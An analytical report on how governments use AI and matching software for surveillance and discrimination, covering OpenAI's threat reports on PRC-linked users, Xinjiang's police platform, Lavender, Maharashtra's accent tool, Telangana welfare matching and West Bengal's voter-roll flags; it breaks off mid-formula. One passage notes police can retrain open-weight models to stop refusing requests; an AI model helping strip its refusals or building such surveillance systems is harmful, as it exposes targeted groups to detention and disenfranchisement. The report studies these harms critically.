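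But it can read much of what people post. In *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), OpenAI described banning a user who had asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The user said the tool was for a government client and would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Such a tool doesn't need the platforms' cooperation if it collects public posts.

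OpenAI believed another user was probably connected to a Chinese government body. That user wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records. The aim was to give early warning of journeys by "high-risk" people whom the authorities linked to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but it gave them only public information.

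Neither the user who promoted the probe nor the user who wrote the Uyghur proposal asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either system. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reported that accounts probably based in China had later sought help designing social media monitoring systems, reaching ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

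Laboratories will find it hard to refuse all such work, because much of it looks harmless. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that existing state surveillance systems rely on sorting texts, mapping social networks and writing code. Russia's Oculus project, for example, detects forbidden material online and monitors people who share it. A programmer could ask for help with each part of such a system separately, without mentioning the police.

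A model's refusal may do little to stop a covert campaign. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan one against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Among other methods, the operators misused platforms' rules to file complaints about dissidents' accounts. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these methods.

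The case only weakly supports the idea that AI lets a few people do the work of many, because the operation still needed hundreds of people. It might have needed more without AI.

OpenAI also reported on influence operations from Russia and Iran in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). As Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of what the centre published. A country can therefore be targeted by AI-assisted manipulation even if its own government controls none of the tools.

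These reports give outsiders a rare look at what officials type into a chatbot, but they cover only accounts that OpenAI noticed, banned and chose to write about. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot" and said they looked like the work of individual users, not of institutions adopting its models on a large scale. An official who doesn't reveal their employer would be hard to identify, and government work that OpenAI permits wouldn't appear at all. The company also presents its investigations as part of its argument for "democratic AI", so it has an interest in which findings it publishes.

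An AI company also cannot follow users who switch to a competitor. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that the actor behind an influence operation exposed by Anthropic had also run a campaign that OpenAI disrupted the year before. The two companies could make the connection because both had published details. If an operator moves to a company that publishes nothing, outsiders probably can't trace it any further.

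### Models that nobody else can switch off

A police agency that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, change its instructions, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep every prompt private. The developer can't see what the agency is doing or withdraw the model.

The Chinese operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report already worked partly in this way. Its staff ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own systems. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* identifies these as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight. VPN Central is a less reliable source than OpenAI, but the choice would make sense. Sorting millions of posts by topic doesn't require the strongest available model, and an agency that hosts its own model doesn't have to expose its work to a foreign company.

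Control of AI can remain concentrated even when models have open weights. Journalists and opposition parties can use these models, but the police can combine theirs with camera footage, travel bookings and arrest records that nobody else has. The resulting system may be more closed to outsiders than one that depends on a foreign laboratory, which could refuse requests or close the account. Export controls might slow police purchases of new hardware, but they wouldn't remove a model the police have already downloaded.

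## How can AI systems turn prejudice against a group into official treatment?

Officials have long discriminated against disfavoured groups using only paper files. When they use AI, the prejudice can come from the data about people, the rule or model used to judge them, the system's mistakes, or the choice of whom to judge. In every case, the harm comes when an official acts on the output.

| Route | Data that enters | Rule or model | Output | Official act |
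|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the group directly | Ethnicity in a resident's file | Subtract points for being Uyghur | Risk score | Monitoring, travel limits or detention |
| Using a proxy | A recording of someone's speech | Classify the accent as Indian or Bangladeshi | "Suspected foreigner", or not | Police check papers and may deport |
| Making more errors for some groups | A welfare application | Estimate the likelihood of fraud | Flag | Officials investigate the applicant |
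| Deploying only against some groups | Phone, travel and electricity records from one region | Flag unusual behaviour | List of people to check | Questioning or detention |

One system can use several of these routes, as the authorities' surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows.

### Ethnicity as an input in Xinjiang

Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press investigation that drew on thousands of pages of classified Chinese government plans. Administrators in Xinjiang sorted residents into high, medium and low risk, often using a score out of 100. They took off points for growing a beard, for being 15 to 55 years old, or just for being Uyghur. Because of that last deduction, conduct that would leave a member of China's Han majority at medium risk could put a Uyghur at high risk.

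Police can also use cameras to classify people by ethnicity. Sania and colleagues cite several "Uyghur detection" algorithms connected to cameras that feed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the region's main police data system. They also describe the platform using flimsy supposed signs of criminality, such as changes in facial expression and skin pores.

The most detailed technical evidence about the platform gives a different picture. For Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the German security company Cure53 took apart a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform. Its code showed what the app asked officials to do:

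1. Officials enter details about residents, from the colour of their car to their height in centimetres.
2. The platform links these to each person's national ID number and adds data on phones, vehicles, electricity use and visits to petrol stations.
3. It flags anything it treats as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else or leaving one's home area without police permission.
4. The app tells an official to investigate, and the official reports back.

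The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials also had to watch for people who avoided their neighbours or seldom used the front door. Some rules were about religion, such as those on donating to mosques or preaching the Quran without permission. But Human Rights Watch found that most of the other suspicious behaviour was unrelated to ethnicity or religion, and that the platform seemed to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang.

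These findings don't necessarily contradict the reports of ethnic scoring. Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it could not see how the central system weighed the data. The risk scores may also have come from a separate tool. Even so, it seems much of the platform could have run on neutral rules while the police detained mainly Muslims.

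### How neutral rules reached one group

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet naming more than 2,000 people held in "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then decided to detain them. An anonymous source had sent the file to Radio Free Asia. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic.

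Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although about 20% of people in that part of Aksu prefecture are not. If officials had ignored ethnicity, around 400 of every 2,000 detainees should have come from other groups, and the chance of picking even 100 Uyghurs in a row would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. Chance is not a serious explanation, although the true probability is harder to calculate because officials often detained relatives together and the file may have covered only Uyghurs in the first place.

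Some of the recorded reasons worked as proxies for being Muslim, such as wearing a veil or studying the Quran without permission. Many others concerned a person's contacts. One woman had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it. The police had recorded the length of the four calls to the second.

Suspicion also spread through families. Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of violence or of planning it. Only about one in five of these detainees, roughly 40 people on the whole list, had supposedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. Most of the rest were relatives of someone who had done so or whom the police had already detained. Families tend to belong to one ethnic group, so a rule that treats relatives as suspects keeps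 suspicion within the group where the police started looking.

It is less clear how many of the detentions would have happened without the platform. An official who had helped to run it told Human Rights Watch that every area had arrest quotas. To meet them, officials arrested drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. A government with such quotas can fill its camps without software. But police searching by hand would have struggled to find a woman with four foreign phone calls. The platform's speed may also have mattered. In one week of June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to "education and training", according to a leaked document described by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. The evidence doesn't support attributing the whole campaign to the platform, but the platform probably affected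 who went to the camps and what officials used as the excuse.

The same official said some colleagues later stopped taking the work seriously. Instead of investigating a person the platform had lost track of, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and record that he had. This gave residents some protection, because the platform still depended on people who were tired or felt guilty. The government had tried to prevent this through the app, which scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and lets supervisors monitor them. Nobody outside the administration seems to have checked the detentions. China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part.

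Where a government installs a system also matters. The company that built Xinjiang's platform built another in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for nearly $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the authorities use the Yinchuan platform, and police elsewhere in China have been planning systems with similar basic designs, so the location alone doesn't prove that the authorities meant to target the Hui.

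A bad rule can also become worse when an AI system is used against one population. Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, was more likely to mark people in Gaza as militants if they changed phones or addresses every few months, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues. Many civilians change both during a war.

### Accent as a proxy for nationality

The government of Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, is developing an AI tool to help police find Bangladeshis and Rohingya who are in the country illegally. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. Gupta (2026) reports in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* that the tool would analyse speech patterns, tone and choice of words for an initial screening. The project has a budget of 30 million rupees. The state's chief minister, Devendra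 Fadnavis, put the tool's reliability at about 60%.

Accent is a poor guide to whether someone is Indian or Bangladeshi. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist, told Scroll that Hindus and Muslims on both sides of the border speak the same dialects. Millions of people moved from what is now Bangladesh to India after the partition of 1947 and the war of 1971, and their families kept their way of speaking. So even a tool that identified every accent correctly would mistake many Indians for Bangladeshis. Another researcher, Gorky Chakraborty, expected Bengali Muslims and migrant workers to suffer most.

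The 60% figure is worrying, although it is unclear what it refers to. Suppose police test 1,000 Bengali speakers, of whom 50 are in India illegally, and the tool is right 60% of the time for both groups. It would flag 30 of the 50, but also 380 of the other 950, a false flag rate of 40%. About 93% of the people it flagged would be in India legally.

More data might help the system recognise accents, but not determine citizenship. Arijit Mukherjee, an AI scientist, told Scroll that the developers would need thousands of recordings from each region. The team has not disclosed what data it is using.

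The tool cannot have caused any deportations so far, because the government was still taking steps to introduce voice recognition in December 2026, as Fadnavis told the state assembly, according to Prokerala's *No record of Rohingyas, Bangladeshis involved in drugs or trafficking in 2026*. Deportations from Mumbai of people whom the state considers illegal Bangladeshis or Rohingya rose from about 164 in 2024 to 1,061 in 2025, and reached 1,227 in the first ten months of 2026. Police had already made serious mistakes without the tool. In June 2025, according to Scroll, they pushed four men from the Indian state of West Bengal into Bangladesh, and the men later had to be brought back.

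Germany has used dialect recognition to check asylum claims since 2017. Tech Policy Press notes that several other EU countries and Turkey tested such technology but decided it wasn't mature enough. The German tool may make mistakes too, but asylum seekers can challenge a refusal in court. Scroll reports that police in Maharashtra and other states with the same ruling party have expelled Indian citizens without giving them time to prove their citizenship.

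### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

A system can treat a group worse even if nobody intends it to and its rules never mention the group. A model trained on few examples of a group usually judges its members less accurately. A model trained on past investigations may also learn whom officials used to suspect. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck used a type of model that lets reviewers see how much each input contributes. It was still biased against non-Dutch applicants, though this design may have made the system easier to examine.

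Face recognition has had the same problem. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, often doing worst on African and East Asian faces. Some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. The technology has since become much more accurate, so these tests are a poor guide to the size of today's gaps. Speech tools have similar trouble with some languages and dialects because developers have few labelled recordings for training and testing.

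Record-matching software can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials use a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the system searches up to 30 government databases and uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person. If the combined records show that a family breaks a rule, such as the ban on owning a car, the system marks the family as ineligible for subsidised food. An official makes the final decision but must give reasons and evidence to overrule the software.

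One of the software's errors affected Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Bee found the car's real owner, and officials accepted that the software had made a mistake. They then refused her a card because of the family's income, although that income was below the limit.

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, but Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of the cancellations because the state only began using it for food cards in 2016. The Caravan links the cancellations to a search for duplicates after officials added numbers from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, to the records.

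In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. By July, officials had processed 205,734 applications for a re-check and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The share of all cancelled cards that were wrongly cancelled could be lower, because families who knew they were ineligible had less reason to apply, so the Pulitzer Center article goes too far in treating 7.5% as a minimum. The share could also be higher, because some eligible families may not have heard about the re-check and some officials may have trusted the software again. If 7.5% applied to all 1.86 million cards, about 140,000 cancellations would have been wrong.

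Nor is 7.5% the false flag rate, which would also have to take in the eligible families who kept their cards.

The figures also don't show whether any community suffered more than others, because the state has published no breakdown by religion or caste. Syed is a common name among Indian Muslims, so a program that confuses people with similar names might make more mistakes about them, but this is a guess until someone counts the errors by religion. The Telangana case is good evidence that matching software can wrongly deny poor people food, but much weaker evidence of discrimination against a religious group.

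### Could software restrain biased officials?

Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of Telangana's information technology department, told Al Jazeera that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. His concern is reasonable, because a prejudiced or corrupt clerk can turn a family away without leaving any record.

However, the state's figures don't show that Samagra Vedika was fairer. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, Ranjan said that it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. But a program that rejected every applicant would filter out 100% of spurious applications. Fairness to eligible families depends on how many of them the program rejected, and whether the clerks had rejected more.

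Better evidence that software can help comes from New York. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of bail decisions there to simulate letting an algorithm choose which defendants to release. The algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This was only a simulation, and real judges may ignore an algorithm's advice. The researchers could also check the algorithm's predictions against what released defendants went on to do, but no such check is possible in Xinjiang because the authorities can define "untrustworthy" however they want.

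Amsterdam made a serious attempt to build a fair system, SlimmeCheck, but failed. City officials scrapped it, citing tests that compared it with the existing process and showed that it performed worse.

Software can also make it harder for a fair official to help. Officials in Telangana could agree with the software without any effort, but needed evidence to disagree. SQ Masood, an activist who brought the Supreme Court case, said that people could once get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, said that a government that has paid for a fraud detector needs it to find enough fraud to justify the cost, so it may accept more people being wrongly flagged.

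### Oversight, concentration or design?

Sania and colleagues followed six systems in six countries through ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing, testing and safeguards to the system's current state. They found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in the features that help authoritarian practices, although they had expected sharp differences. In both kinds of country, systems combined data from many sources, relied on gaps in the law, or had safeguards that users ignored.

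Surveillance systems can also escape oversight when many separate owners hold the data. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from the cameras they buy. These customers get no legal or ethical training. Informal data sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and the company can't detect abuse by its users.

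The study gives better evidence that harmful features exist in democracies than of how much harm they do there. It covers only surveillance and predictive systems with enough public documentation, and it looks for features that enable abuse but not for ones that prevent it. It also doesn't weigh the systems by scale, so a vague entry in an American search log and a flawed detention rule in Xinjiang both count as weaknesses.

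Comparing individual systems is more informative:

| System | Who ran it | What put a group at a disadvantage | Outside correction | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | One city department | More false flags for non-Dutch applicants | Audits and published test results | The city scrapped it |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Regional police | Detection of Uyghurs and rules about religion | No sign of review by courts or prosecutors | It is still expanding |
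| Lavender, Gaza | An Israeli military unit | Signs of suspicion that are common in wartime | Little public information | The military has reportedly stopped using it |
| Flock Safety, United States | Many separate customers | No group disadvantage reported in the study | Search logs too vague to audit properly | It is still expanding |

The design of the first three systems affected who was at risk. However, a design flaw lasted only while nobody with the power to remove it did so. One department ran SlimmeCheck, just as one police authority ran the Xinjiang platform, but the department did not have concentrated control because outsiders could inspect its work and the city could overrule it.

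Oversight can't explain the whole difference between Amsterdam and Xinjiang, because Amsterdam wanted to avoid discrimination, whereas the authorities in Xinjiang were carrying out a campaign against Turkic Muslims. Telangana is a useful comparison because there is no evidence that its government set out to target a particular group. Oversight existed there, but the Supreme Court's order came six years after the state adopted the software. In The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards*, one of the judges asks why the state had given cardholders no notice before cancelling their cards. A notice naming the supposed car would have let many families dispute the match at once, without any change to the software or to who controlled it.

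This suggests that weak oversight is the main reason a biased or faulty output becomes lasting harm. Concentrated control seems to matter more where the people in charge are hostile to a group, as in Xinjiang, where they could set quotas, choose the rules and monitor the officials who carried them out. If Maharashtra starts using its speech tool, comparing it with Germany's could test this further. Researchers would need to know how often each tool wrongly flags people and how many of those mistakes are corrected before officials act on them.

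## What happened when software flagged voters in West Bengal?

West Bengal is a state in eastern India that borders Bangladesh, and about 27% of its people are Muslim. A regional party, the Trinamool Congress (TMC), had governed it since 2011. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that leads India's national government, had never won a state election there. In late 2025, a few months before the next state election, the Election Commission of India began to re-register the state's voters and used software to help decide which registrations were in doubt.

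The Commission is a national body that keeps the voter rolls and runs elections. It began the exercise, called a Special Intensive Revision, in the state of Bihar in June 2025, then extended it to 12 more states and territories. In West Bengal, the Commission removed about nine million names from the rolls before people voted in April 2026. The BJP won 207 of the 294 seats.

### Matching voters to an old roll

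West Bengal's last revision of this kind was in 2002. The Commission now asked voters to show that they or a relative appeared on the 2002 roll, a step it called "mapping". It promised that people who did this would need no documents. Everyone else would have to attend a hearing and produce one of 13 documents.

Software can check such links only if the old roll is digital, and West Bengal's was on paper and mostly in Bengali. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, found that the Commission had digitised the old rolls of all 12 states hastily, without testing the results in detail. A senior official did not know whether the accuracy was 95% or 60%. Another program then converted the Bengali text into English. In late December, West Bengal's chief electoral office admitted to its district officials that turning the 2002 rolls into data files had produced "sporadic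 errors".

By then, the Commission had also started to look for "logical discrepancies" among voters who had mapped successfully. Its software flagged a voter in any of five situations:

1. More than six voters had linked themselves to the same person on the old roll.
2. The voter was less than 15 or more than 45 years younger than the parent they named.
3. The voter was less than 40 years younger than the grandparent they named.
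4. The relative's name did not match the entry on the old roll.
5. The voter's gender did not fit their name.

Ordinary families can easily break these rules. If a woman has a daughter at 18 and that daughter has a son at 20, the woman is only 38 years older than her grandson. A man with three children and four grandchildren has seven descendants who might all name him.

The software largely did rule-based matching, although press reports often call it AI. Its five rules are fixed comparisons of names, ages and numbers, which a spreadsheet could make. The Week (2026) quoted the lead researcher of the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata research group that has compiled much of the data on the revision, asking how the Commission had programmed its AI to identify Muslim names. AI may have helped to read the scanned pages and convert the names, since tools for those tasks often use it, but the Commission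 has not disclosed its methods. The case is therefore better evidence about centrally controlled software than about AI in particular.

### From 13 million flags to 2.7 million deletions

By mid-December, the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17% of the voters. By 2 January, the number had fallen to 9.5 million. The Commission did not explain how officials had resolved the other cases, though the Reporters' Collective confirmed that in at least one state the Commission kept adjusting the software during the revision.

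The Commission then added new filters, and the number of people under suspicion grew again. By 24 January, officials had prepared more than 15 million summonses, including those for unmapped voters. They had delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended a hearing.

When the Commission published its roll on 28 February, it left out 6.0 million people whose cases were still "under adjudication". The Supreme Court had already stepped in, letting trial judges from West Bengal and two other states decide the disputed cases amid a "trust deficit" between the state government and the Commission, according to Telangana Today (2026). The judges settled nearly 200,000 cases a day, according to Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals*. They restored 3.25 million people to the roll and removed 2.72 million, which leaves about 40,000 cases that the public figures don't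 account for.

The economist Debraj Ray (2026), in *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority*, put the official numbers together:

| Step | Voters (millions) |
|---|---|
| Roll before the revision, 27 October 2025 | 76.64 |
| Removed before the draft roll of 16 December | −5.82 |
| Added after the draft roll | +0.19 |
| Removed through applications for deletion | −0.55 |
| Held for adjudication | −6.01 |
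| Roll published on 28 February 2026 | 64.45 |
| Restored after adjudication | +3.25 |
| Roll after adjudication | 67.70 |

The Commission also added about 500,000 names in April, but did not publish how many went to each constituency.

Most of the deletions did not depend on the discrepancy software. The 5.82 million people removed before the draft roll had not returned their forms. Local officials had recorded 2.42 million of them as dead, 1.99 million as moved away, 1.22 million as absent, and the rest as registered elsewhere or missing for other reasons. Adjudication accounted for only about 30% of all deletions.

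The software was also poor at identifying who should lose their vote. Judges cleared more than half of the people whose cases they decided. Even if every adjudicated deletion came from the mid-December list, about 10.4 million of the 13.1 million people on it were not removed through adjudication. If the later decisions were all correct, the software wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the people who belonged on the roll.

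In Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India where Muslims are a much smaller share of the population than in West Bengal, the same software flagged 23.5 million people, or 41% of voters. But Sabir Ahamed, founder of the Sabar Institute, told Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, that no other state put voters under adjudication on a scale close to West Bengal's. The outcome apparently depended more on how officials handled the flags than on how many voters the software flagged.

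### Who lost their place on the roll

Muslims made up 34% of all people deleted, compared with 27% of the population, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). Hindus made up 63% of the deletions and 70.5% of the population. These totals suggest a moderate imbalance, but they combine two very different processes.

The imbalance was much larger among people deleted after adjudication. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that, judging by surname, 70.2% of the people on the Commission's published lists were Muslim. If this figure and the 34% are both right, Muslims made up about 19% of the other deletions, less than their share of the population.

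*How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal's Election* (Dey, 2026) reports that as the Muslim share of a constituency rises, deletions of dead, absent and relocated voters become less common and adjudicated deletions become more common. The Wire found the highest rates of draft-roll deletion in Kolkata and other cities, where people move more often, and the most adjudicated deletions in Muslim areas near the border.

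Alt News examined the 302,573 voters placed under adjudication in six constituencies. Muslims made up 92.6% of these voters but 51.7% of the combined electorate. About 42% of Muslim voters were under adjudication, compared with 3.5% of Hindu voters. Six constituencies can't represent all 294 in the state, and several of them have unusually large Muslim populations. But a larger Muslim population doesn't explain why Muslim voters were 12 times as likely as Hindu voters in the same six seats to be placed under adjudication.

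Name matching could explain much of it. The Reporters' Collective found that the software treated ordinary spelling changes as mismatches, such as "Mohammed" to "Md" or "Sheikh" to "Sk". Ahamed described a Bengali abbreviation of Abdul Jabbar that a translation program could turn into "Ah! Jabbar". Such spellings can act as a proxy for religion, and every district used the same software.

Hindus and tribal people also had such names. "Chattopadhyay" and "Chatterjee" are two forms of the same Hindu surname. Many members of the Oraon tribal community spell their surname "Xalxo", but the software converted the Bengali version to "Khalkho" and raised a flag.

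Ahamed believes that the Commission deliberately instructed the system to mark Muslim names. He gave no direct evidence for this, but argued that such a large skew could hardly be accidental. A crude spelling rule can produce a large skew, however, if one community's names vary more in spelling. The very large number of flags in Madhya Pradesh also suggests that the rules were badly designed for everyone. Still, the Commission could have known about the skew in January, when notices were piling up in Muslim areas. Outsiders can't rule out deliberate targeting without seeing the filters the Commission added.

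There is better evidence that the software changed who came under suspicion. Before the Commission introduced the discrepancy rules, it was mainly unmapped people who had to attend hearings. According to Ahamed, less than 2% of Muslims in Malda, Murshidabad and other border districts were unmapped, compared with 14.3% of voters in areas where many Matuas live. The Matuas are a Hindu community that includes many refugees from what is now Bangladesh. Without the new rules, relatively few Muslims in the border districts would have had to attend hearings.

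Voters flagged by the software had to satisfy a judge, usually with old documents, to avoid being deleted. The Wire noted that this was especially hard for families whose villages the Ganges had washed away. It also found that judges rejected far more people in some constituencies than in others, and that the differences did not simply follow each constituency's Muslim share. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between cases, but the hearings were so rushed that luck probably played a part too.

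### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices". It said that electoral registration officers, who are legally responsible for the roll in each constituency, signed the notices after "application of mind", meaning they had considered each case.

But two of these officers, according to The Reporters' Collective, said that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. One person signing 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day would have about seven seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds that Israeli analysts reportedly spent on each target recommended by Lavender. A senior state official said that the officers used the Commission's software to print notices in bulk, and that whether this amounted to applying one's mind was "a question of degree, I suppose".

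For the first few weeks, the Commission let local officials disregard minor errors. But as deadlines approached, many found it safer to summon everyone flagged. One booth-level officer, the lowest rank of election official, thought half of the people summoned at that booth could have stayed at home if the Commission had let officers review the flags. Another said they served notices even for a one-syllable difference. District officials asked for written guidance on resolving the discrepancies, but the Commission had given them none by the time the Reporters' Collective wrote about it.

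Many of these witnesses were anonymous, and the journalists interviewed officials from only a few places. But internal records, which show the number of notices across the state, support the witnesses' accounts. The Commission did not reply to the journalists' questions.

The Commission's stronger arguments are that the roll needed revising and that its rules were neutral. A roll that nobody had thoroughly checked since 2002 was bound to contain many dead people. Ray calculates that the 2.42 million deaths on the list are about what a backlog of five and a half years would produce. According to Alt News, the Commission says that the discrepancy check was a software flag for inconsistent records and that it applied the same criteria to every community. That may be true, but the same criteria can still affect communities very differently, as the problem with spelling shows.

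The Commission also had reason to expect trouble. During the Bihar revision, it told the Supreme Court that software for finding duplicate voters had varied in accuracy and had flagged many people who were not duplicates. It dropped that software in Bihar but used different, untested software in the next round of states.

On 27 May, three weeks after the election result, the Supreme Court upheld the revision in the case about Bihar. Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise* says the court found the exercise constitutional and proportionate. The judges had finished hearing arguments on 29 January, when West Bengal's officials were still sending out notices. Newslaundry's *SC upholds SIR, says ‘it advances free and fair election’* (2026) adds that the Commission may examine citizenship for the roll but cannot finally determine it, and must presume in favour of people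 already registered. By the time of the judgment, millions of registered voters in West Bengal had already had to prove their eligibility.

### Appeals that came too late

On 10 March, the Supreme Court had ordered appeal tribunals to be set up. Former high court judges led the 19 tribunals, and the Court said that voters should be able to see the recorded reasons for their removal. But in April the Court ruled that people with pending appeals could not vote, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026).

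According to Devdiscourse's *Bengal SIR*, only 1,607 (about 0.06%) of the 2.72 million people whom judges had removed won their appeals in time to vote.

Most of the tribunals' early decisions favoured voters. ThePrint's *Bengal SIR* reports that they had decided 6,581 appeals by 14 May and allowed 4,043 of them. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR*, citing an official reply to a member of parliament, reports that by 7 August their decisions had put or kept 75,443 people on the roll and excluded 7,339.

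The tribunals' decisions show that many removals were mistaken, but they don't give a reliable error rate. The count behind the 91% figure mixes appeals from people who wanted to return to the roll with appeals from people who wanted to remove somebody else. The Wire points out that a person might count as "included" because a challenge to their registration had failed. Those whose appeals the tribunals heard first may also have had unusually strong cases or good lawyers.

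The number of deleted voters who appealed is uncertain. In August, a lawyer told the Supreme Court that deleted voters had filed only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals. *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026; a lakh is 100,000) reports that in September the Commission put the number at 2.2 million, with the other 1.6 million appeals challenging people's inclusion. If the Commission is right, the earlier claim that three-quarters of the people removed by adjudication had never appealed is badly wrong. The Commission's own officials filed some of the challenges to included voters, trying to remove people whom the judges had restored.

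By mid-September, the tribunals had decided 102,231 appeals, or 2.7% of the total, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). The Wire had earlier calculated that they were deciding about 552 a day. At that rate, they would need 11 years to decide 2.2 million appeals from deleted voters, even if they heard no others. The Supreme Court has said they should finish before the parliamentary election of 2029, so they would have to work about five times as fast.

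The Court's latest order, on 23 November, addressed part of this problem by telling the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and put off challenges to people already on the roll, according to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*. It also ordered the Commission to add tribunals in consultation with the state's chief justice, and gave priority to Kolkata because of its upcoming municipal elections. In August, Justice Joymalya Bagchi had argued for hearing deleted voters first because removal meant "denuding a voting right", according to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*.

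Some people say they had little to appeal against. Jain (2026) reports in *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* that five deleted voters told the Supreme Court in October that they had received neither a notice nor an order giving reasons. The Court has not yet established whether that is true or how common it was.

Removal from the roll can affect more than the right to vote. According to The Wire, a senior official told *The Telegraph*, an Indian newspaper, that deleted voters who had not appealed would lose all government benefits. A family could therefore lose its subsidised food because of a spelling mismatch. BJP leaders, including the state's new chief minister, have suggested that they will treat deleted voters as non-Indians, though The Reporters' Collective points out that this goes against the limits the Supreme Court set.

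### Did the deletions decide the election?

Many commentators compared the number of deletions in each constituency with the winner's margin. Grover (2026), in *4 tests, 1 question*, found 82 BJP wins in which deletions for reasons other than death exceeded the margin. Adjudicated deletions alone exceeded the margin in 26 BJP wins and 21 TMC wins.

Grover also compared deletions with the swing, the total change in the margin since the 2021 election. Pandabeswar was the only seat the BJP won where adjudicated deletions exceeded the swing. The TMC won there by 3,803 votes in 2021 and the BJP won by 1,398 in 2026, a swing of 5,201, and there were 5,898 adjudicated deletions. This test is too strict for judging who would have won, because reversing a result means overcoming only the final margin. But it does show that adjudicated deletions can't account for most of the BJP's gains.

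Comparisons of this kind don't account for how the deleted people would have voted. Grover warns against assuming that they all supported the TMC, since some could have backed the BJP or smaller parties. Ray's analysis addresses this by stating its assumptions.

Ray begins with about 6.0 million "contestable" deletions. These are the 2.7 million adjudicated ones and 3.3 million people whom officials had recorded as absent or moved away. The dead and people registered elsewhere are not included. The model then has two settings:

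- The turnout setting, *h*₂, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the deleted people vote at the same rate as their neighbours, which was about 92% across the state. At 1 all of them vote, and at −1 none do.
- The partisanship setting, *h*₁, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, they divide their votes as their neighbours did. At 1, they all vote for the runner-up.

For each seat, *t* is the local turnout, and *r* and *w* are the vote shares of the runner-up and the winner. The share of deleted people who vote is

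*p* = *t* + *h*₂(1 − *t*) if *h*₂ is 0 or more, and *p* = (1 + *h*₂)*t* if it is negative.

The runner-up's lead among them, as a share of their votes, is

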